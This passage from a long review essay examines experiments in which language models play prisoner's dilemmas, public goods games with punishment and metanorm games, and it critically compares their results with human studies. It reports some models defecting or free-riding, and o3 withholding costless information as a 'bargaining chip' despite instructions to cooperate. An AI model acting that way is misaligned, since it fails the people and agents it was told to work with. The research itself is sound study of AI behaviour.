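
This affects whether defecting was the self-interested choice. The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma are 300, 200, 100 and 0, a hundred times those in the standard table, so the threshold for cooperation is again a continuation probability of 1/2. In the public goods game, a lone free rider gets 250 points instead of 200, and everyone gets 100 once cooperation has collapsed, so the threshold is (250 − 200)/(250 − 100), or 1/3. A self-interested player who thought another round fairly likely therefore had some reason to cooperate, at least if it expected others to respond to its choices. The models that defected nearly every time played as if each round were certain to be the last.

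### Ten rounds in mixed groups

In the third experiment, Li and Shirado formed groups of four with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, from all GPT-4o to all o1. They ran 100 groups of each type, and each group played ten rounds. Before each new round, the players learned what the others had chosen and received another 100 points. The players did not know in advance that the game would repeat, and they never learned how many rounds there would be.

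Groups made up only of GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of only o1 stayed at about 20 per cent. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went by, and its contributions fell faster when there were more o1 players. o1 contributed a little more than it did in all-o1 groups, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. Groups with two of each model began at 57.5 per cent cooperation and ended below 50 per cent.

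At first, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the mixed groups by free riding on GPT-4o's contributions. As GPT-4o withdrew its contributions, o1 had less to exploit. GPT-4o also could not direct its response at the free riders alone, since a player who stops contributing hurts the remaining cooperators just as much. That is probably part of why cooperation decayed instead of spreading.

After ten rounds, the all-GPT-4o groups had earned 3,932 points on average and the all-o1 groups 740. These figures must be gains on top of the points handed out each round, because a group that never contributed would still have 4,000. Full cooperation would add another 4,000, so the GPT-4o groups earned 98 per cent of the possible gain and the o1 groups less than 19 per cent. With the handed-out points included, the average player finished with about 1,983 points in the GPT-4o groups and 1,185 in the o1 groups,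 a large gap but much smaller than the roughly five-to-one ratio between the gains.

### Fast and slow decisions in people

Li and Shirado took their title and hypothesis from a 2012 paper in *Nature* by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. Rand and his colleagues argued that people learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, so they cooperate by intuition even with strangers they will never meet again. When people stop to think, the researchers argued, they notice that this game rewards selfishness.

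In the best-known test, students played a public goods game in groups of four, with $4 each to contribute or keep. Some had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried students contributed about 15 percentage points more. Unlike the language models, the students knew that the interaction would end after one decision.

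However, around half of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and the original analysis left them out. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants, following a protocol that Rand had helped prepare. With everyone included, the hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the other group, which is effectively no difference. It contributed 10.37 points more when people who broke the time limits were excluded.

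The exclusions can produce that gap even if haste has no effect. People who decide slowly tend to be less generous, and dropping those who missed the deadline removes them from the hurried group but leaves them in the delayed group. In the replication, about 66 per cent of the hurried group decided too slowly, while 7.5 per cent of the delayed group decided too quickly. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results fit this kind of selection, with no causal effect of time pressure.

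Including everyone also has a drawback, because if two-thirds of a group ignore the deadline, the comparison will understate its effect on those who obey it. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, designed tests to deal with the compliance problem and found support for intuitive cooperation. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* reports the effect even in a game presented as a contest that people could win only by not contributing.

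Meta-analyses haven't settled whether intuition makes people more cooperative, but they suggest that any effect is small. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, by Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, pooled 82 experiments with 29,087 participants and found a positive overall effect. That result depended on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, and without them no clear effect remained. *Altruism, fast and slow?*, a review of 22 studies of giving, found an overall effect very close to zero. In repeated play, *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* found that time pressure increased cooperation only in the first rounds.

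The human research therefore lends little support to the idea that deliberation in general makes agents selfish. Li and Shirado's results don't depend on it, since they could make a model write 15 steps and did not have to hope that it would comply. (Prompting again until the list had the right length is a mild form of the same selection, but it was needed only occasionally.)

Li and Shirado suggest that training explains these results. Human feedback rewards models for considerate answers, which would account for the spontaneous giving. They suggest that reasoning methods come partly from work on games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and that models may apply the same approach to games where everyone can gain. None of their experiments examines training, so this remains a conjecture.

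### Withholding help that costs nothing

If reasoning makes a model selfish, the model should help less when helping is expensive, but it has no reason to refuse when helping is free. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a game in which helping is free. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each need four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has each piece. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. Each agent earns money only from the tasks it completes, but all have instructions to cooperate and maximise total revenue.

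A simple program that asks for everything it needs, sends whatever others request and submits tasks immediately completes about 204 tasks. To find out why models fell short of this, Yadav and colleagues automated requests in one test, where agents still chose whether to share, and sharing in another, where agents still had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. The researchers also searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first.

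| Model | Normal play, % of 204 tasks | Requests automated, % | Sharing automated, % | Notes with such phrases, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 0.3 |

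OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of refusal to share. It did almost perfectly when sharing was automatic and very badly when it had to share information itself. In its notes, it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip" and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. All the o3 agents ended up with less money as a result. When Yadav and colleagues added a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output nearly tripled. So o3 responded to its own payoff, but it haggled when sharing made no difference to that payoff.

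The case for classing o3-mini as uncooperative too is less convincing. Automating its requests cut its output from 50 per cent to 17 per cent, and it then submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it already had everything it needed, down from 95 per cent. Failing to submit finished work is not withholding, and its notes rarely mention bargaining. The volume of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

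Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and it shared almost everything. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, but it shared fairly readily in this experiment. A model that helps when it loses nothing by doing so would be expected to behave this way, although the instruction to cooperate, which Li and Shirado did not give, may explain the difference equally well. The experiment did not switch reasoning on and off in any model, so it cannot measure the effect of reasoning. It does show that reasoning models can be very helpful, and that o3's refusals need some explanation other than calculated self-interest. The study's title claims more than its data support, because general capability had no significant relationship with output in either direction across the eight models.

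### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and o1 from December 2024, while all eight models in the zero-cost game are from 2025. Li and Shirado found that reasoning made models less generous. In single-round games, that generosity has largely disappeared, since the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defect with or without reasoning.

In repeated games, however, De Melo and colleagues found that average cooperation with scripted partners hardly differed between Claude 3.5 (56.8 per cent) and the reasoning model Claude 4.6 (56.7 per cent), while GPT-5.2 cooperated more than GPT-4o (54.4 against 42.9 per cent). The newer models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an extortionate one. The older models cooperated in only 74 per cent of rounds with the generous partner. Reasoning may help a model notice when cooperation is worth continuing,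 although the two generations also differ in many other ways.

Results within a model family are no longer consistent either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the opposite of what Li and Shirado found for the same pair. In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much the same with thinking on or off.

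Current models do show concern for others in some settings. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT Sol 5.6 could choose to end its own operation and give its counterpart 10,000 extra credits. It did so less than half the time in most conditions, but at high rates when the prompt described the counterpart as its own continuation, or as a model with different weights and similar capabilities.

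Models that answer without reasoning don't always cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in four social dilemmas with written reasoning removed and varied how many past rounds they could see. In the public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time, regardless of how much history it saw. Llama-4-Scout always contributed when it saw no history, but only about 70 per cent of the time when it could see 80 rounds. In some of the other games, cooperation varied widely from one run to the next.

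## Public goods games in which agents can punish and reward

When o1 free rode in Li and Shirado's mixed groups, GPT-4o could respond only by contributing less, which also hurt the other contributors. A player who can punish can instead fine only the free rider. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* gives this as the main advantage of punishing free riders over withdrawing from cooperation.

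But punishing a free rider lowers the punisher's own payoff. If the punishment makes the free rider contribute, the whole group gains, including second-order free riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others. They earn more than the punishers, so if successful behaviour spreads, punishers become rare and ordinary free riding becomes profitable again. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* therefore treats punishment as a collective good with its own free-rider problem.

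Reputation can give an individual a reason to punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents punished a selfish player 64.8 per cent of the time when others could see them, and 48.9 per cent when nobody could. Other players entrusted more money to agents that had punished, so being seen to punish could benefit an agent.

### Seven agents and two groups

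Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, largely removed that motive by giving the agents new labels in every round. Seven copies of one language model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

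Every agent received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend these on each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 tokens away. The other group had no sanctions. Agents could not send messages, but they saw their own record for the last five rounds, including the reasons they had given, and an anonymous record of everyone else's choices.

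An agent's payoff for the round was

(20 − c) + 1.6 × C/n + 20 − s + r − 3p.

Here c is the agent's own contribution, C is the total contributed in its group and n is the number of members. The agent spends s tokens on sanctions, and receives r reward tokens and p punishment tokens.

If all seven agents join the same group and contribute everything, the pot holds 140 tokens, grows to 224 and returns 32 to each. The other 20 tokens bring each agent's total to 52. If nobody contributes, each finishes with 40.

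If six agents contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the pot returns 27.4 tokens to each, so the free rider gets 67.4 and the contributors get 47.4. If each contributor then spends one token on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and is left with 49.4, which is less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. But if one of the six refuses to punish, that agent saves a token, the free rider keeps 52.4, and free riding is worthwhile again.

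Punishment also lowers the group's total payoff. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. The average payoff is therefore 40, plus 0.6 times the average contribution, minus 4 times the average number of punishment tokens per agent.

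### Cooperation with few punishments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested four non-reasoning models and three reasoning models. They ran one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. They counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Tokens contributed, of 20 | In sanctioning group, % | Free riders, % | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
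|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 0 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 0 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59 | 0 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100 | 0 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 69 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48 | 51 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43 | 7 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
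| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70 | 30 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The non-reasoning models never free-rode, and three of the four almost always chose the sanctioning group. All the models gave more rewards than punishments. GPT-4o hardly punished and earned the most, although Llama contributed five more tokens per round.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that non-reasoning models consistently did better than reasoning models, but GPT-4o-mini is an exception. It earned less than o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort, and about the same as o3-mini at medium effort. By the formula above, punishment reduced earnings in GPT-4o-mini's groups by about 7.5 tokens per agent each round.

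The experiment copies one that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran with 84 people over 30 rounds and published in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports that only 36.9 per cent of the participants chose the sanctioning group at first. In the first round, free riders earned 30.2 in that group and 49.7 in the other. But from the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders outside it, and people began to move into it. By the last round, 92.9 per cent had joined the sanctioning group, where the average contribution had reached 19.4 tokens.

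About 80 per cent of people contributed more after moving into the sanctioning group, and 27 per cent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Most newcomers (63 per cent) also started punishing at once, although they could have left that to others. The second-order problem shrank as cooperation grew, because there were fewer free riders to punish. Towards the end, contributors who punished earned under 2 per cent less than those who did not.

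People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas no model gave more than 0.88. Gürerk found that people raised their contributions after being punished, but rewards had no significant effect. In a follow-up where one group could only reward, cooperation started fairly high and then declined. So the models reached similar levels of cooperation while relying more on rewards than on punishment, even though rewards on their own failed to sustain cooperation among people.

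Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare their models with an average human contribution of 18.3 tokens, but that figure covers only people in the sanctioning group, and people outside it contributed 2.9. The comparison is reasonable for Llama, which was nearly always in the sanctioning group, but it exaggerates the gap for a model like o1-mini, which mostly stayed outside. The share of people in the sanctioning group, 92.9 per cent, is from the last round, while the models' shares are averages over the whole game.

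### Four patterns and the agents' stated reasons

Over the 15 rounds, the four non-reasoning models settled into high contributions. o1-mini's contributions collapsed towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed a nearly constant amount, often 10 tokens, regardless of what the other agents did. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection. The evidence for this last pattern is one run of each model.

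The researchers asked every agent to explain each decision and used GPT-4o to sort the reasons into 15 types. For decisions about how much to contribute, the cooperative models cited fostering cooperation in 91.5 per cent of cases and o1-mini in 28.1 per cent. o1-mini cited free riding in 28.3 per cent of cases, and the cooperative models almost never did. The researchers had first grouped the models by behaviour, so it is unsurprising that cooperators gave cooperative reasons. The reasons may also be rationalisations.

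When choosing a group, both the cooperative models and o1-mini gave economic reasons in 94.5 per cent of cases, chiefly raising their own payoff. Llama justified a full contribution as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong within a single round, because a token contributed to a group of seven returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for the round. Some of the non-reasoning models' cooperation may therefore come from misjudging the payoffs. But Llama also mentioned influencing how others would reward it, which could justify a contribution over several rounds.

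The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also weaker in this experiment, because the prompts asked every model to write its reasoning before its choice, and to "reason deeply about the best strategy" when choosing a group. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning in every round and still cooperated, although in Li and Shirado's experiment requiring five steps of reasoning removed most of its cooperation.

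### More reasoning effort in o3-mini

o3-mini provides the most direct evidence about reasoning because the model stayed the same while its effort changed. The paper's subtitle states that reasoning models become free riders, but o3-mini's average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Free riding fell from 7 per cent to zero and then jumped to 30 per cent. Payoffs fell at each step, from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0.

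Payoffs fell because of punishment. Without it, the same contributions would have produced average payoffs of 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 tokens. Punishment reduced payoffs by about 1.9, 5.2 and 10.6 tokens per agent in each round. At high effort, the agents would have done better if none had contributed or punished, since each would then have had 40 tokens.

Human groups can start out just as badly. In the first round of Gürerk's experiment, members of the sanctioning group contributed 12.7 tokens and earned 38.1, so punishment reduced their earnings by about 9.5 tokens each. People soon had little left to punish, but o3-mini at high effort still earned an average of 37.0 over 15 rounds, and its contributions kept rising and falling.

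That result comes from a single run, however, as does the one for o1-preview, which cost $55 to run once. Seven copies of a model reacting to each other for 15 rounds make 105 contribution decisions, but these are not independent observations, because one early quarrel can affect everything that follows. The other models had five runs each. This makes o3-mini's rise from low to medium effort somewhat more credible, but the paper doesn't report how much average contributions varied between runs. (It does attach a spread to each average, but it gives one even for the models with a single run, so the figure must measure something else.)

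The evidence for a difference between Llama and o1-mini is much stronger. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the game with both models under seven variations, changing the multiplier, the cost and strength of punishment, the number of tokens or the wording of the instructions. Each variation had only one run, but Llama contributed at least 85 per cent of its tokens every time, and o1-mini free rode in at least 45 per cent of cases. It is unclear whether reasoning causes the difference, because the models come from different companies and also differ in their training.

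### Whether the sanctions made any difference

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had no condition in which sanctions were unavailable to everyone, so their experiment can't show that sanctions sustained the cooperation. Some evidence suggests that sanctions didn't sustain it. When the researchers reduced a punishment from 3 tokens to 1, Llama's contributions didn't change. GPT-4o cooperated almost perfectly in Li and Shirado's ten-round groups, where nobody could punish or reward. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a public goods game than at the start, and only one model's contributions declined, although human contributions usually decay in such games.

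Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds with and without a punishment stage, in which a player could spend one token to remove three from another player. In Teo's benchmark human experiments, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. It lowered them in all six Qwen models, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

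One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong agents. Three of the six tended to punish high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the opposite. Some people also punish high contributors, often to get back at those who punished them, but the models showed almost no link between receiving punishment in one round and giving it in the next. Teo treats the targeting result as provisional because it changed with model size and wording. The program also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't read an answer, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

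Agents that write their own rules don't seem to choose peer punishment either. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of GPT-OSS-120B agents propose and vote on rules in 30 runs, ten of them public goods games. They report that no group proposed punishment, although an automated search for good rules found it. But their examples of the agents' rules include a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, so the claim holds only for punishment that one agent pays to inflict on another.

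### Punishing those who do not punish

A group can try to solve the second-order problem by also punishing agents that fail to punish defectors. Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm in 1986. His simulated agents had two traits, boldness (how readily they defected) and vengefulness (how readily they punished), and more successful agents left more offspring. As *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* describes, vengefulness first drove boldness down. But punishing lowered the punisher's own payoff, so vengefulness then became rare, boldness recovered and the norm collapsed.

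With metanorms, agents who did not punish defectors risked punishment themselves, which gave them a reason to punish, and the norm survived. However, Axelrod used a single trait to govern both punishing defectors and punishing non-punishers. If agents can punish defectors without also punishing non-punishers, the punishment of non-punishers dies out, because it also lowers the punisher's payoff and agents free-ride by leaving it to others.

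In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024), seven GPT-4 agents played a version of this game. Each agent took a test worth about 50 points and could cheat to gain about 30 more. The agents then saw who had cheated and discussed it, and any agent could give up 20 points to make another lose 90. The prompt gave each agent scores out of 7 for boldness and vengefulness.

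The study's abstract reports that the agents formed metanorms against those who failed to punish cheating, but the results describe nearly the reverse. In two of ten rounds with agents prompted to be both bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated, and the agents punished those who had punished cheating. In two other rounds, cheaters retaliated against an honest agent that had punished a fellow cheater. This is loosely a rule about punishment, but it protects cheating, whereas Axelrod's metanorm suppresses it. Agents with low scores for either trait rarely punished anyone, so the prompt largely determined whether agents punished at all.

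In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the scores with short personality descriptions that GPT-4 wrote and rephrased, and let the more successful ones spread over 40 generations. One of five trials ended with many cheaters, while in two the cheaters quickly disappeared. The experimenters specified less in this experiment, although the outcome still depended on the personalities in the first generation.

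### The Diner's Dilemma

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested metanorms in a game where diners have agreed to split the bill. Each diner chooses either a budget meal or a more expensive one that they prefer. Whoever orders the expensive meal passes most of the extra cost on to the others.

Eight Llama-3-70B agents ate in two groups of four, and each had one of four strategies in its prompt. Moralists order the budget meal and punish both defectors and anyone who fails to punish. Cooperator-punishers also order the budget meal but punish only defectors. Easy-going cooperators never punish, and reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them. The strategies come from a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who showed that moralists can keep cooperation going because those who don't punish are punished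 too. They also showed that moralists could stabilise almost any behaviour this way, including behaviour that helps nobody.

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and copied the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^−(difference in payoffs)).

If the other agent earned 3 more, the chance of copying was 95 per cent. The researchers started from two different mixes of strategies and ran each mix with three prices for punishment, making six simulations of ten meals:

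| Cost to the target for each point the punisher pays | First mix (2 of 8 reluctant) | Second mix (3 of 8 reluctant) |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the language model | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
| 3 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers | Moralists only |
| 6 | Moralists only | Moralists and cooperator-punishers |

Punishing strategies won only when the researchers stated the costs. The differences between the lower rows probably mean little, because once only moralists and cooperator-punishers remain, everyone orders the budget meal and nobody deserves punishment. The two strategies then earn the same, and which one wins is random. The researchers ran one simulation per condition, so even the effect of stating the costs needs to be replicated.

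The prompts supplied the strategies, the agents followed them with near-perfect accuracy, and the formula determined which ones spread. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues describe the result as norm emergence, but the agents didn't invent the punishing strategies or decide to adopt them. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out Boyd and Richerson's strategies in a social setting described to it, and that the strategies then behave roughly as the mathematics predicts.

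### Norms and instructions

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. Under it, a shared pattern of behaviour is a norm if it meets two conditions. First, the pattern disappears when agents lose the means to reward and punish each other, or such pressure originally established it in that group. Second, similar groups can settle on different patterns. Both tests require only evidence about behaviour, so they apply to agents whose inner workings nobody understands.

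Llama's contributions in the public goods game don't look like a norm by this standard, because they barely changed when punishment became weaker and were high in every variation the researchers tried. A disposition from training, which all seven copies of the model would share, explains this more simply. Removing all sanctions would test this better, since Llama could still reward others when punishment was weak. The evolving personalities in Horiguchi and colleagues' last experiment come closer to passing the second test, because different trials ended differently, but nobody removed punishment to see whether honesty would last.

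Anagnou and Salge also point out that experimenters usually supply the stakes. For example, Horiguchi and colleagues let high-scoring strategies multiply. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no explicit goal, but they told the agents that they were in a "public goods game" and explained the payoffs. The language models' training data probably included descriptions of such games.

Instructions can also determine whether punishment works on its target. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a loss. This is mostly evidence about a single agent, but it points to an assumption behind the payoff formulas, since a fine deters only an agent that is trying to avoid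 losses.

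## The repeated prisoner's dilemma across 25 language models

An agent in a two-player prisoner's dilemma can punish a defector only by defecting too, because the game has no separate fine. Whether cooperation returns depends on how long the agent keeps defecting. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* with a scripted partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated after that. OpenAI's GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

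In the version of their paper published in 2025, Akata and colleagues varied the option letters, their order and the currency. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in all but two variants, both of which paid in coins. The paper also described GPT-4 as selfish. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0, so exploiting this partner for nine rounds earned 90 points, while tit-for-tat would have earned 74. But GPT-4 gave up the same kind of profit when it cooperated in all ten rounds with a script that never defected. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and never again, fits both results better than selfishness does. GPT-4 did forgive when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and went back to cooperating in round three.

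### Ten cooperation games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), Felipe Affonso tested many more models, 25 from seven developers, on 38 games. He classed ten of these as cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and one game each about a shared resource, a restaurant bill and a crowded bar.

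Each prompt gave the rules, the full history of play and the total number of rounds, usually ten. The options were abstract letters such as J and F. The program drew a new pair of letters for each game and shuffled their order in every round, so a model couldn't end up cooperating because it liked a word or a position. (In Li and Shirado's experiments, cooperation was always Option A.)

Sixteen of the models, mostly small and cheap ones, played live against each other and copies of themselves, and also against scripts such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. The nine larger models played only against the scripts, once for each combination of game and script.

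| Model | Opponents | Cooperation, % | After partner cooperated, % | After partner defected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scripts | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scripts | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Scripts and models | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Scripts | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Scripts | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Scripts and models | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
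| GPT-5.4 | Scripts | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Scripts and models | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Scripts and models | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scripts | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Scripts and models | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scripts and models | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | Scripts | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Scripts and models | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
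| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Scripts and models | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Scripts and models | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Scripts and models | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The cooperation rates run from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso sometimes presents them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma, but they average over all ten games and all opponents, which makes them harder to interpret. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs were 7, 3, 1 and 0, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. The bar game is not a social dilemma, because a player who expects a crowd does better by staying at home.

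The models were much more alike in games that need coordination but little sacrifice, with coordination rates between 62 and 85 per cent. The models that cooperated little in the prisoner's dilemma were therefore not simply bad at games.

### Developers, generations and reasoning

The small OpenAI models became less cooperative with each generation. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3 per cent of rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini in 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3 per cent. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for 3. These comparisons are fair because the models in each series are of a similar class and faced the same kinds of opponents. Affonso emphasises a steeper fall, from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class.

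The larger models do not follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7 against 56.2 per cent). The newest models in the study are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and no other study discussed in this section uses newer ones. A single release can change a model family's cooperation rate by 20 percentage points or more, so these figures are a poor guide to models released since mid-2026.

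Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. He bases this on averages and ranges and reports no formal test. In a rough check using his published rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance between the 25 models, but randomly dividing the models into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Dividing them into just two groups, the nine larger models and the other sixteen, accounts for 36 per cent. The larger models averaged 55 per cent cooperation and the others 30 per cent. Since the two groups also met different opponents, the data cannot show how much of this gap comes from the models.

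Opponents matter a good deal to a model that reciprocates. Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 50 per cent of the time. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and reacted at its own usual rates, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds after the first, instead of 37. That would close a little under half of the gap between them. (The estimate is crude because a partner's cooperation is partly a response to the model's own.)

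The evidence for a developer effect is better among the nine larger models, which all faced the same scripts. The four from Anthropic cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, and the five from OpenAI and Google between 23.0 and 56.2 per cent. These rates distinguish Anthropic's larger models from the rest, but OpenAI's and Google's overlap too much to tell those two companies apart.

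Reasoning made little difference to cooperation rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 26.5 per cent of rounds with thinking switched on and 28.5 per cent with it off. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3 per cent with it on and 39.8 per cent with it off. Li and Shirado, by contrast, found that cooperation collapsed with reasoning.

One reason may be that the models without thinking also wrote out some text before choosing, so the comparison was between more reasoning and less. Another may be that some of them already cooperated so rarely that their rate could not fall much. Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the repeated game, with abstract labels, an announced last round and many uncooperative partners, it cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time.

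### Reciprocity and forgiveness

The last two columns of the table show how each model responded to its partner's previous move. Most models cooperated far more often after cooperation than after defection. Affonso calls the Claude models "strict reciprocators" and compares them to tit-for-tat. He calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they cooperated after fewer than 3 per cent of defections, and likens them to grim trigger.

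However, these rates cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger. Both strategies always answer a defection with a defection, so both would have a rate of zero in the last column. They differ only when the partner goes back to cooperating, because tit-for-tat then resumes cooperation and grim trigger does not. Akata and colleagues tested for this directly with a partner that defected once and then cooperated. A non-zero rate in the last column instead measures willingness to cooperate before the partner has returned to cooperating.

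The labels also depend on how a model plays the last round. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in that round, which lowers its rate of cooperation after a partner's cooperation to 77.5 per cent. If partners cooperated about as often in round nine as earlier, its rate for the other rounds was roughly 87 per cent, not far from Claude's. GPT-4.1 meets Affonso's numerical definition of a grudge-holder, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator.

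Llama-3.3-70B was the most unusual model because it cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, so a partner could get more cooperation from it by defecting. But when another group of researchers gave the same model a plainly worded prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated every time after mutual cooperation.

### Strategies under neutral wording

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that described "an interaction with another agent" over several rounds, with a choice between L and R. The prompt avoided the words "game", "cooperate" and "defect". L was the cooperative option, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models had to answer with one letter and no explanation.

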